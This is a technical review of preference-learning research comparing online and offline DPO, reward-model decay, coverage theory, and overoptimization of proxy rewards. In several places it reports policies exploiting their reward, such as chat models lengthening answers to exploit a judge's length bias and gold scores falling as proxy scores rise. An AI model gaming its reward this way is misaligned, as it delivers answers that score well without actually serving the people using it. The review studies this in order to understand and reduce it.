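In the main comparison, methods that got all their gold labels in advance did much worse than those that got some during training. On Word Collector, DPO on fresh answers with gold labels reached 16.2 with a loop budget of 4,000 labels, while the best method with 50,000 labels in advance reached 7.8.

D2PO did better still on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, and it reached the top score sooner on Unique Nouns. On Math Expressions it had no clear advantage over using gold labels alone. Singhal and colleagues say only that the gain may depend on the task. One possible reason is that judging is about as hard to learn as solving on this task, contrary to their starting assumption. To tell which of two chains of arithmetic is closer to correct, a judge more or less has to work them out.

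Singhal and colleagues say that D2PO reaches the impossible Word Collector score of about 35 mentioned earlier with 100 gold labels, while DPO on fresh answers with gold labels needs 300. But the gold-label method's best score with the whole budget, in any configuration the paper lists, was 16.2. The figure of 35 appears in both the first version of the paper, from May 2024, and the later one. It would make sense for Unique Nouns, where one method in the table above reached 33.2 and two of the printed sample answers earned 35 and 40. The sentence may name the wrong task, but this is a guess. Either way, the threefold reduction in labels shouldn't be quoted as a Word Collector result.

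There is a further complication in comparing methods by gold labels alone, which is that D2PO trains its policy on far more pairs. To narrow this difference, Singhal and colleagues let the gold-label method go over each batch several times before moving on. The effect on Word Collector was large:

| Passes over each batch | Pairs processed in total | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 12.1 |
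| 2 | 8,000 | 14.9 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 12.3 |
| 16 | 64,000 | 2.1 |

A few extra passes get more out of each label, but after that the policy seems to overfit to a handful of answers. With 16 passes it scored below even offline DPO. Mixing in pairs from earlier batches didn't help either, and the best score with it was 14.5. The researchers used four passes in the main comparison, which was the best setting for the gold-label method.

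On this task, D2PO trained stably on 64,000 silver-labeled pairs, all of them new. The run that collapsed processed the same number, but it used 4,000 pairs 16 times each. New answers with some wrong labels were evidently more useful for this policy than old answers with perfect labels.

The same arithmetic applies to the disputed "100 against 300" comparison. Whichever of the two tasks it belongs to, D2PO would have trained on 1,600 silver-labeled pairs by the time it had used 100 gold labels. The other method would have processed 1,200 pairs in four passes over its 300 labeled pairs. The two policies would have had a similar amount of training, so D2PO would have reduced only the number of gold labels needed.

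### How a fixed reward model loses accuracy

Singhal and colleagues suspected that a fixed reward model does worse because it gets less accurate as the policy changes. To test this, they tracked how often the reward model and the rule ranked pairs of the current policy's answers the same way.

For the fixed reward model trained on 50,000 pairs, agreement generally fell during training, especially on Word Collector and Math Expressions. At some points it was about 50%, the level expected by chance, so the policy was training on silver labels that were unrelated to the rule.

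A second measurement mostly answers the objection that the pairs themselves get harder as the policy improves. An improved policy writes answers that resemble each other, and answers with 14 and 15 listed words are harder to rank than answers with 2 and 9. On answers sampled during D2PO training, Singhal and colleagues compared the updated reward model with the one from the start of the run. The updated model stayed above chance and even improved over training, while the original often did worse. Both models judged the same pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs can't explain the difference between them.

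*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers wouldn't solve the problem. Training finds the reward model that best fits those answers. If the model can't represent the true reward exactly, the best fit on those answers is generally not the best fit on the answers the policy writes later. In Word Collector, for instance, a reward model might learn that helpful-sounding prose tends to contain more of the listed words. That would work on ordinary chat answers but fail once every answer is full of helpful-sounding phrases.

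Very few new labels may be enough to correct this. In a small side experiment, Singhal and colleagues took answers from the first sixteenth of D2PO training, updated a reward model on five gold-labeled pairs, and tested it on 250 others. Accuracy rose from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns, from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation, and from 60% to 61% on Word Collector. Using 50 pairs was hardly better than using five. The accuracy of a judge trained with the DPO loss, starting from the same data, barely changed on any of the tasks, even after 50 pairs.

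With 250 test pairs, the standard error of each accuracy is about three percentage points, so the Word Collector change means little, but the other two changes are probably real. The researchers call the experiment inconclusive. The judges were already weak before the update, when none agreed with the rule on more than 60% of the policy's early answers.

Other researchers have tried to keep the reward model accurate without collecting new labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting a reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO, using labels only from the original preference data, and finds that this makes the true reward rise faster. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy together at each step, training both on the policy's own answers.

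### The policy as its own judge

A policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward. Singhal and colleagues used this reward to label the policy's own answers in D2PO, which removes the need for a second model. With this setup, training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math Expressions and did poorly on Word Collector. On Contrastive Distillation, self-labeling was the best option they tested, but training failed there too when gold labels made up a smaller share of the data.

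The process reinforces itself. The implicit reward is higher for the answer whose probability has risen by a larger factor since the start of training. If the policy labels that answer as preferred, the DPO step raises its probability further, whether or not the label was correct. Only the occasional gold label counteracts this. Singhal and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the policy's noisy labels impair its ability to judge.

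They also tested a separate judge trained with DPO on gold labels only. It did about as well overall as the standard reward model. This is good evidence that the feedback causes the failures, because the separate judge computes its scores by the same formula as the policy. Contrastive Distillation may be the exception because its gold reward has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, which could make it unusually easy for the policy to represent.

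These results all come from very small models. OPT-125m has less than a hundredth of the parameters of many current open models, and even the math policy has only 1.3 billion. Three runs are enough to trust a difference as large as that between 12 and 33.2, but not to rank methods with similar scores. The PPO results are the least reliable, since PPO is sensitive to its settings and Singhal and colleagues found it less stable than DPO. These runs also don't show how scale would affect the decay of the reward model. A larger reward model might generalize better to unfamiliar answers, but a larger policy might be quicker to find answers that the reward model overrates.

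### Fresh answers with exact labels

Later experiments used much larger models. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that writes the training answers. The original model writes all the answers in offline DPO, while online DPO refreshes the copy at every step. They also tested intermediate settings, refreshing the copy every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

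One of the two tasks was solving math problems, where a program checked the final answer against a reference. Each training pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Neither objection to the D2PO comparison applies to this task, because there is no reward model that could lose accuracy and the starting model wrote the offline pairs. The other task was answering real users' chat requests, and a fixed reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses during training.

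The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and, for AlpacaEval, the length-corrected share of chat answers that GPT-4 preferred to a fixed opponent's. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
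| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 |

Training on fresh answers raised Math500 scores by about five points, even though every label was exact. Refreshing the model copy that generates the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after every update. The standard errors on Math500 are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, small enough to separate offline DPO from the other methods but too large to rank the others. These errors come from sampling 50 solutions per problem, so they leave out variation between training runs.

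The advantage was far larger in chat, but the judge there is another language model, and part of the gain may come from exploiting that judge. Lanchantin and colleagues observed that answers grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. To limit this, they used a length-corrected score to choose which checkpoint to report. Training on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

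Online training runs would suddenly diverge, and refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable to use in chat. In math, when the researchers kept the reference model fixed instead of updating it with the policy, answers sometimes collapsed to very short ones and the reward fell. The policy's word choice also became much less varied in online math training. The researchers tested only one starting model, which they name as a limitation.

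### How much the reward model contributes

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) used a known reward to study what the reward model adds, a question that remains even if fresh answers help with exact labels. This known, or gold, reward is a trained model based on Mistral-7B, and the labels are sampled from its scores under the Bradley–Terry model. The policies are Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

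One experiment compared offline DPO with an iterative version that first fits a reward model to the offline labels. Then, in each of three rounds, the policy writes several answers per prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and the policy trains on that pair. This version gets no new gold labels after the start, so both methods have the same information about the true preference, and in theory the reward model can't add any. The iterative version still did better. With the larger policy, its average win rate was 72.7%, compared with 63.3% for offline DPO.

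Zhang and colleagues found that the reward model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. Both started from the same model and trained on the same labels. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward could memorize all of them, while the reward model stayed at chance. This suggests that the implicit reward did worse because it is more flexible and so needs more data to learn the real pattern.

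To see how much of the gap this explains, the paper kept the offline answers and trained DPO to match the reward model's probabilities as well as the plain labels. This raised the win rate to 68.0%, closing half the gap in win rate and about a third of the gap in average gold reward. The paper calls this result comparable to iterative DPO, but iterative DPO's win rate is still almost five points higher, and fresh answers are the obvious candidate to explain the rest.

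Part of the benefit in this experiment comes from averaging out noise. Each random draw records one outcome of an uncertain comparison, and a reward model can estimate the underlying probability from many draws. Zhang and colleagues prove that this advantage disappears when the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. The labels in the D2PO tasks are of that kind, so the reward model must have helped there for another reason, most likely because it could label new answers.

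Relying on a reward model hurts performance when enough labels are wrong. Iterative DPO, which uses a reward model, still outperformed offline DPO with 30% of labels flipped. With 45% flipped, its win rate fell to 11%, compared with 38% for offline DPO.

### Fixed and updated reward models at larger scale

The large-scale study most similar to D2PO is *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the human judge.

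Their online method labels one pair of answers per prompt, updates the reward model after every 64 labels, and uses the updated model to pick further pairs from 16 sampled answers for training the policy. As in D2PO, these labels train the reward model, which supplies most of the policy's training signal. The full method also estimates the reward model's uncertainty and selects the pairs whose labels should be most informative. It matched the performance of offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. The offline version fits one reward model to answers from the starting policy, then keeps it fixed.

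The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, and updating the reward model is only one part of it. Another part is a small positive constant added to every training signal, without which the policy's performance collapsed after a while. A separate comparison is more relevant to the D2PO question. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy online without a reward model, the best version they could find improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with their own method. They also project that a million labels would replace a billion, which extrapolates far beyond their experiments.

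Online training can also do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, scored answers with a fixed public reward model. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline throughout and varied more. The paper attributes this to online training reinforcing answers that the reward model overrates, whereas offline training uses the reward model only once, on answers it can score fairly well. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses a weaker model to label data for a stronger one, warns that its method may do poorly online unless the labeling model keeps up with the policy.

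This fits the decay that Singhal and colleagues measured, but fits their rankings less well. In their tasks, DPO on fresh answers beat offline DPO even with a fixed reward model. Their reward model had learned from 50,000 labels that followed the rule used for evaluation, so it at least started out consistent with the evaluation. A general-purpose reward model may differ from the evaluation from the start, and online training would then widen the difference.

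A judge does not always get worse as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a language model as judge, calibrated before training so that its scores work as probabilities of being correct, and checked it against an answer key during training. Over 100 steps and 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy. The run was short, though, and a judge can be right on average and still rank individual answers badly. The policy also improved less than the quality of the reward might suggest. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all eight were right or all eight were wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from comparing them.

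## Bandit and length experiments that vary where the best answers lie

Training on fresh answers helped in most but not all of the experiments above, possibly because tasks differ in how often the starting model already gives good answers. Tajwar and colleagues tested this by writing rewards whose best answers were either common or rare under the reference model. In one task they also changed which answers the preference data contained.

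### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, containing 0, 3 and 6 words from a target list, and the reward $r$ is the number of target words. With $\beta = 2$, the closed-form optimum multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/2)$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

| Target words | Reference probability | $\exp(r/2)$ | Product | Optimal probability |
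|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 20.09 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The mean count rises from 1.05 to about 3.3, and the best answer becomes seven times as likely as before.

If the offline data consist of pairs drawn from the reference model, only about 10% of pairs contain the best answer, because each pair misses it with probability 0.95². More than half of the pairs contain the same answer twice and provide no preference information. Out of 1,000 pairs, on average about 350 compare 0 words with 3, 70 compare 0 with 6, and 25 compare 3 with 6. A dataset of 20 pairs has a 13% chance of not containing the best answer.

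If the preference data omit the best answer, more labels on the other two don't help identify it. With Bradley–Terry labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the 3-word answer is 1.6 times as likely as the 0-word answer. Probabilities of (0.38, 0.62, 0) and (0.04, 0.06, 0.90) for the 0-word, 3-word and missing answers both fit this ratio, and the loss has no term for the missing answer to separate them. The same would be true if the missing answer were gibberish with a reward of −6.

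Researchers call this a problem of coverage, meaning how well the data represent the answers a good policy would give. Sampling from the current policy can improve coverage during training. At the optimum in the table, 58% of new pairs would contain the best answer. But the policy must first produce that answer occasionally, and at a starting probability of one in a million, the early batches would almost certainly not contain it.

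### A bandit with two reward shapes

The simplest task that Tajwar and colleagues built is a bandit problem, in which a learner makes a choice and immediately receives its reward. There are 100 numbered tokens. The prompt is one token, the answer is a sequence of ten, and the reward is the average score of the ten. They used two scoring functions for a token $a$:

$$R_1(a) = e^{-((a-70)/10)^2}, \qquad R_2(a) = e^{-((a-20)/10)^2}$$

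A token at the reward's peak scores 1, a token 10 places away scores 0.37, and a token 20 places away scores 0.02. The reference model's probabilities follow a heavy-tailed curve that peaks near token 15, so token 20 is a common choice and token 70 is only about an eighth as likely. If the tokens are independent, an answer of ten 70s is roughly a billion times less likely than an answer of ten 20s.

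The policy is a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters. It trains on the true reward, so errors in a reward model can't explain any of the results.

### Three length tasks

The language tasks use answer length in place of token numbers. Here the policy trains against a reward model learned from preference pairs, while the researchers track the true length.

| Task | Preferred answer | Best answers under the reference model | Preference data |
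|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Rare | Similar to the reference model's answers |
| Mode Length | The one closer to a length of 203 | Common | Similar to the reference model's answers |
| Skew Length | The shorter one | Rare | Mostly cut short |

The target of 203 is the average length in the dataset, so a policy in Mode Length starts out close to the best answers. In Skew Length, Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the answers to a random length drawn from an exponential distribution, which favors short lengths, and left the other 5% as the model wrote them. The data therefore include many short, high-reward answers but few of the long ones that the policy writes at the start, so from the first step the reward model has to score text that is rare in its training data.

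The study has no task in which the best answers are common but the data are unlike the reference model's answers, so it can't show whether poor coverage matters when the policy needs to change only a little.

### On-policy sampling and negative gradients

Tajwar and colleagues sorted training methods by whether they use on-policy sampling and whether they use a negative gradient. On-policy sampling means training on answers that the current policy wrote. A negative gradient explicitly lowers the probability of particular answers. DPO applies one to the losing answer in each pair. PPO applies one to answers that score below average, because implementations usually subtract the average score first.

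| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| On-policy DPO, on-policy IPO | Yes | Yes |
| Offline DPO, offline IPO | No | Yes |
| On-policy RWR, on-policy best-of-N | Yes | No |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N, Pref-FT | No | No |

REINFORCE is a simpler relative of PPO that uses each sampled answer for only one update. Identity preference optimization (IPO) is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. The remaining methods imitate good answers. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) gives high-scoring answers more weight, best-of-N imitates the highest-scoring of several answers, and Pref-FT imitates the preferred answer in each pair. These three methods lower the probability of bad answers only indirectly, by raising the probability of good ones, because probabilities must sum to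 one.

Sampling can be more or less on-policy. In the length tasks, the researchers used 64 answers for each update but varied how many answers the policy wrote in each batch. With batches of 256, the later updates on each batch used answers written by an earlier version of the policy.

### When each property helped

In the bandit, small and frequent batches gave faster learning and higher reward with both reward shapes. Stale answers did much less harm when the peak was at token 20. Similarly, in the length tasks, fresher answers generally helped PPO, RWR and REINFORCE in Min Length and Skew Length, but made little difference in Mode Length.

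Negative gradients also helped most when the best answers were rare. DPO produced much shorter answers than Pref-FT in Min Length and Skew Length, and the two did about equally well in Mode Length. Because DPO and Pref-FT differ in more than the negative gradient, the bandit offers cleaner evidence. There, adding a single term to best-of-N to lower the probability of rejected answers greatly improved its results and brought it close to IPO. In a simpler bandit with one-token answers, however, plain best-of-N did better than IPO when the peak was at token 20.

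The final results for the tasks with rare best answers are below. Higher is better in the bandit, and 0 is the best possible length.

| Method | Bandit reward, peak at 70 | Min Length | Skew Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| PPO | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy RWR | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Combining the two properties gave the best or joint best result in every column. But offline DPO did just as well in Min Length and beat PPO there, so on-policy sampling wasn't necessary for a good final result. It mainly saved time, since on-policy DPO took 0.4 hours and offline DPO took 1.3. The middle rankings are uncertain because the reported spreads for PPO in Min Length (25.4) and offline DPO in Skew Length (14.0) are larger than their averages.

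Offline DPO may have done well in Min Length because overshooting carries no penalty in that task. The DPO loss pushes the policy toward shorter answers, and the best answer is the shortest possible one. Geng and colleagues' policy overshot in the same way when it learned to prefer more section headings. In the bandit with its peak at token 70, by contrast, a policy can miss on either side, and offline IPO fell short of on-policy IPO by 0.10. A length task with a distant but finite target, such as 50, would have tested this explanation directly.

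Some runs also made several updates on the same batch. PPO did about as well with eight updates as with one, probably because it limits the influence of answers that the current policy would no longer give. Best-of-N improved with two updates but could get worse with many more, much as extra passes over gold labels first helped and then hurt in the D2PO experiments.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute both benefits to what they call mode-seeking. Imitation raises the probability of all the good answers in the data. On-policy methods and methods with a negative gradient tend to concentrate on a few answers the policy already favors, which moves probability faster. Their proofs for simple distributions show that this can happen even when the policy could represent the ideal distribution exactly, because the methods approach it differently and training usually stops early.

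### The check on AlpacaFarm data

To see whether the results hold for realistic text, Tajwar and colleagues had Pythia-1.4B write two answers to each AlpacaFarm prompt. A reward model trained on human preferences chose the better one and served as the gold reward. Fresher answers again led to higher gold reward for both RWR and REINFORCE. DPO also improved on the reference model more than Pref-FT did, both here and on UltraFeedback, where the policy was the larger Mistral-7B and a different reward model judged the answers.

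This supports half of the original finding. The researchers could choose where a written reward peaked, but not where a trained judge's scores did. They assumed that the best answers were rare under the reference model, because preference labels tend to favor much longer answers than the model normally writes. Both properties helped, as predicted, but the check includes no realistic task where they should make little difference. The closest evidence comes from a concurrent study they cite, where different methods performed similarly when the same AI model supplied both the answers and the preferences.

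They also didn't vary the quality of the reward model, which they list as a limitation.

### What happens to answers outside the data

DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely. Tajwar and colleagues reproduced this in the bandit with IPO. With few prompts, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. With more prompts, both became less likely, and the probability went to answers that weren't in the data.

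Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out when this is dangerous. They measure coverage by the largest factor $C$ by which a policy can raise any answer's probability above its reference probability:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

In the three-answer example, a policy that always gave the 6-word answer would raise that answer's probability by a factor of 20. If DPO's implicit reward has an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers, the trained policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This bound requires a $C$ that holds for every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning with a reward model needs one that holds only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If the reward model's scores are bounded, the KL penalty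 keeps the policy within that range because it applies to the policy's own answers.

Their counterexample has three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. A policy can fit the true reward almost perfectly on the other two and still give the third some probability. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, and so is its penalty in the standard objective. Ordinary language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so an infinite penalty shouldn't occur in practice. However, $C$ can be very large, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

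Whether the answers that gain probability are good depends on how the policy generalizes. Song and colleagues showed this with two synthetic tests, each with 10,000 preference pairs:

- In one test, 100 answers shared 16 numerical features that determined the reward, and the data covered 50 of the answers but not the best one. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the unseen best answer more likely while the preferred answers in the data became less likely. Here the fall in probability was a sign of success.
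- In the other, 500 answers had unrelated random rewards and the data covered half of them. DPO still made the unseen answers more likely on average, although nothing in the data indicated which of them were good.

The paper also illustrates the good case with three answers, but the example doesn't work as printed. Its reward weights give the unseen answer a reward of 1 and the other two answers rewards of 10 and 5.5, so a policy that learned this reward would avoid the unseen answer. Swapping the two weights fixes the example.

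Song and colleagues then applied their diagnosis to real data. Their method, HyPO, keeps the offline DPO loss but adds a penalty on the policy's KL divergence, which it estimates from new, unlabeled answers written by the policy. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. This suggests that some of the advantage of on-policy sampling comes from controlling drift rather than from new preference information. PPO's win rate in earlier work was still higher than HyPO's, and the researchers suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

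### Exact tests of where DPO ends up

In a problem with three answers, researchers can calculate the policy that minimizes the loss and check whether training reaches it. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, using a true preference distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An answer's chance of winning a comparison is its probability divided by the sum of both answers' probabilities, so the first answer beats the second two times out of three. With $\beta = 10^{-5}$, DPO and IPO both put all the probability on the first answer, while their proposed method, EXPO, recovered the true distribution.

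They regard DPO's result as a failure, but it is what the standard objective asks for. These preferences correspond to a reward equal to the logarithm of each answer's true probability. If the reference model is uniform, the closed-form optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $p(y)$ is 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimum is exactly the true distribution. At $\beta = 0.25$ the first answer gets 94%, and at $10^{-5}$ it gets practically everything. The experiment therefore raises a question about the goal. Someone who wants the best answer every time should be content with DPO's result, while someone who wants answers in proportion to how many people prefer them needs a different objective.

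A second test used two prompts. The reference model already matched the true distribution on the first and was wrong on the second. Hu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can improve the model on the second prompt without making it worse on the first. DPO's closed-form solution shows why. If the reference model already gives the correct probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, training at $\beta = 1$ squares and renormalizes them, so the optimum becomes about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. EXPO preserved the correct distribution on the first prompt, and it also had higher win rates than DPO on human preference data. But win rates can rise for other reasons, so this result doesn't show that preserving correct distributions caused the improvement.

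They also observe that if each pair has a single fixed label, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss doesn't depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. This matters for every task with a written rule. In the word-count example, DPO with fixed labels on all three comparisons would move toward giving the 6-word answer every time. It would approach 0.25, 0.40 and 0.36 only if the labels were random draws from the Bradley–Terry model. In practice the reference model still matters, because training starts from it and usually stops well before the minimum.

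DPO can also fail when coverage is good. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* explains its counterexample, described earlier, geometrically. Each policy that a network can represent corresponds to an implicit reward, and DPO finds the implicit reward nearest the true one. If none matches exactly, the nearest may correspond to a poor policy.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) is a theoretical study of how a policy trained on its own answers converges to the target policy. It begins with policies that depend on a fixed set of numerical features, like those in Song and colleagues' 100-answer test.

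Small problems are well suited to refuting general claims. A single counterexample with three answers can disprove the claim that DPO always finds the same policy as reinforcement learning with a reward model. Small problems can also isolate a mechanism, as when one added term brought best-of-N close to IPO. But Song and colleagues prove only that a bad policy can fit the data well, which doesn't mean that training from the reference model would normally find it.

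Small problems also can't show how common a failure is in practice. Outside the bandit, Tajwar and colleagues found that preferred and rejected answers both became less likely on AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B, while preferred answers became more likely on UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B. They suspect that the larger model and the greater contrast between the answers in each pair explain the difference, but both factors changed between the two experiments.

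## Experiments with a trained model as the judge

When Tajwar and colleagues used a trained model to score answers, they could no longer choose which answers would score best. Many researchers accept this loss of control because a trained judge's score depends on the whole answer and its prompt, whereas a word count or length target reflects very little of the text. The judge's scores are as repeatable as a written rule's, but they depend on the text in ways too complicated for a learner to reproduce exactly.

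### Sentiment classifiers as the known reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried their method on a mock task before using human labels. A version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters continued excerpts from books by 24 tokens. The gold reward was the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, from a classifier that the researchers had trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, where $p$ is the probability that the text is positive. A text rated at 50% has a reward of 0, and one at 99% has a reward of 4.6. The simulated annotator always chose the continuation with the highest gold reward. Training GPT-2 on a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices gave almost as much gold reward as training it on the classifier directly.

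Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the best possible policy. They drew many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by $\exp(r/\beta)$, as in the closed-form optimum. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ gives a curve of the most reward a policy can earn at each KL divergence. The curve shows how much reward a trained policy could still gain, which its final reward alone would not show. PPO ended well below the curve after 2 million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

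The estimate works only for policies fairly close to the reference model. A policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats (units based on the natural logarithm) tends to produce answers that the reference model produces roughly once in $e^K$ samples. At 8 nats that is about one in 3,000, and sampling enough answers was impractical for Ziegler and colleagues at their largest divergences.

Rafailov and colleagues used the same kind of plot to compare training methods in their film-review task. For each method, they varied the setting that controls how far the policy moves, using target divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. The plot showed DPO's advantage over PPO by comparing the methods' rewards at equal divergence. Comparing only the highest reward from each method could have favored whichever one moved the policy furthest.

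Neither plot shows whether people would like the text. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 5,000 human judgments about which continuations were "positive and happy", labellers preferred its output to that of the classifier-trained model in 77% of contexts. The classifier had learned from product reviews, and its scores evidently didn't match well with what people consider a happy turn in a story.

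### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues kept the gold scores out of training, so every policy optimized an imperfect estimate of them. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to assign fixed labels to 100,000 pairs of answers and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. The proxy reward models trained on these labels have between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy has 1.2 billion in most experiments.

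They optimized against each proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The second was PPO without a KL penalty. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. This is called overoptimization, because optimizing past the peak lowers the score that the proxy is supposed to estimate.

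For best-of-$n$, one can calculate the KL divergence without running any model. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from $u = 0$ for the worst to $u = 1$ for the best. The reference model produces every rank equally often, while the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ over the chosen answers. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, so

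$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 1{,}000$ this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats.

| Samples $n$ | KL divergence in nats | $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward as a function of the square root $d$, measured from the starting policy's average. The constants $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper) have different values for the two methods:

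$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak lies at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is its position.) For PPO the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak lies at

$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

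and its height is $b$ times this distance. The best-of-$n$ curve is back at zero at twice its peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. The PPO curve takes about 7.4 times the divergence. Beyond those points the gold model scores the answers lower than the ones the policy gave before any optimization.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ before running the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and it predicted the new results well. However, this extrapolation is smaller than the range of $n$ suggests, because sixty times as many samples increases $d$ by only 30%. The researchers did not test the PPO formula this way, and it can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

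### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies let the policy go further before the gold reward fell. For PPO, the same value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, while $b$ shrank as the proxy grew. The position of the gold reward's peak depends exponentially on $b$, so small changes in $b$ matter. With $a = 1$, for instance, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

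Proxies of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and proxies trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655, so the limit was the amount of data rather than the number of training steps. Larger models needed about as many comparisons to pass the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspect it may be specific to their setup. The D2PO experiments started with 1,600 gold labels, below this threshold, but a reward based on word count may take fewer examples to learn than one based on human preferences.

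Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The result is compatible with HyPO's gain from a KL penalty, because stopping early also helps a policy that would otherwise drift too far.

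PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, though it reached a higher peak. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean equal optimization when the methods differ, which is a reason for caution with plots of reward against divergence. Such plots are still informative in the comparison of DPO with PPO, since both methods aim at an objective that penalizes divergence. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

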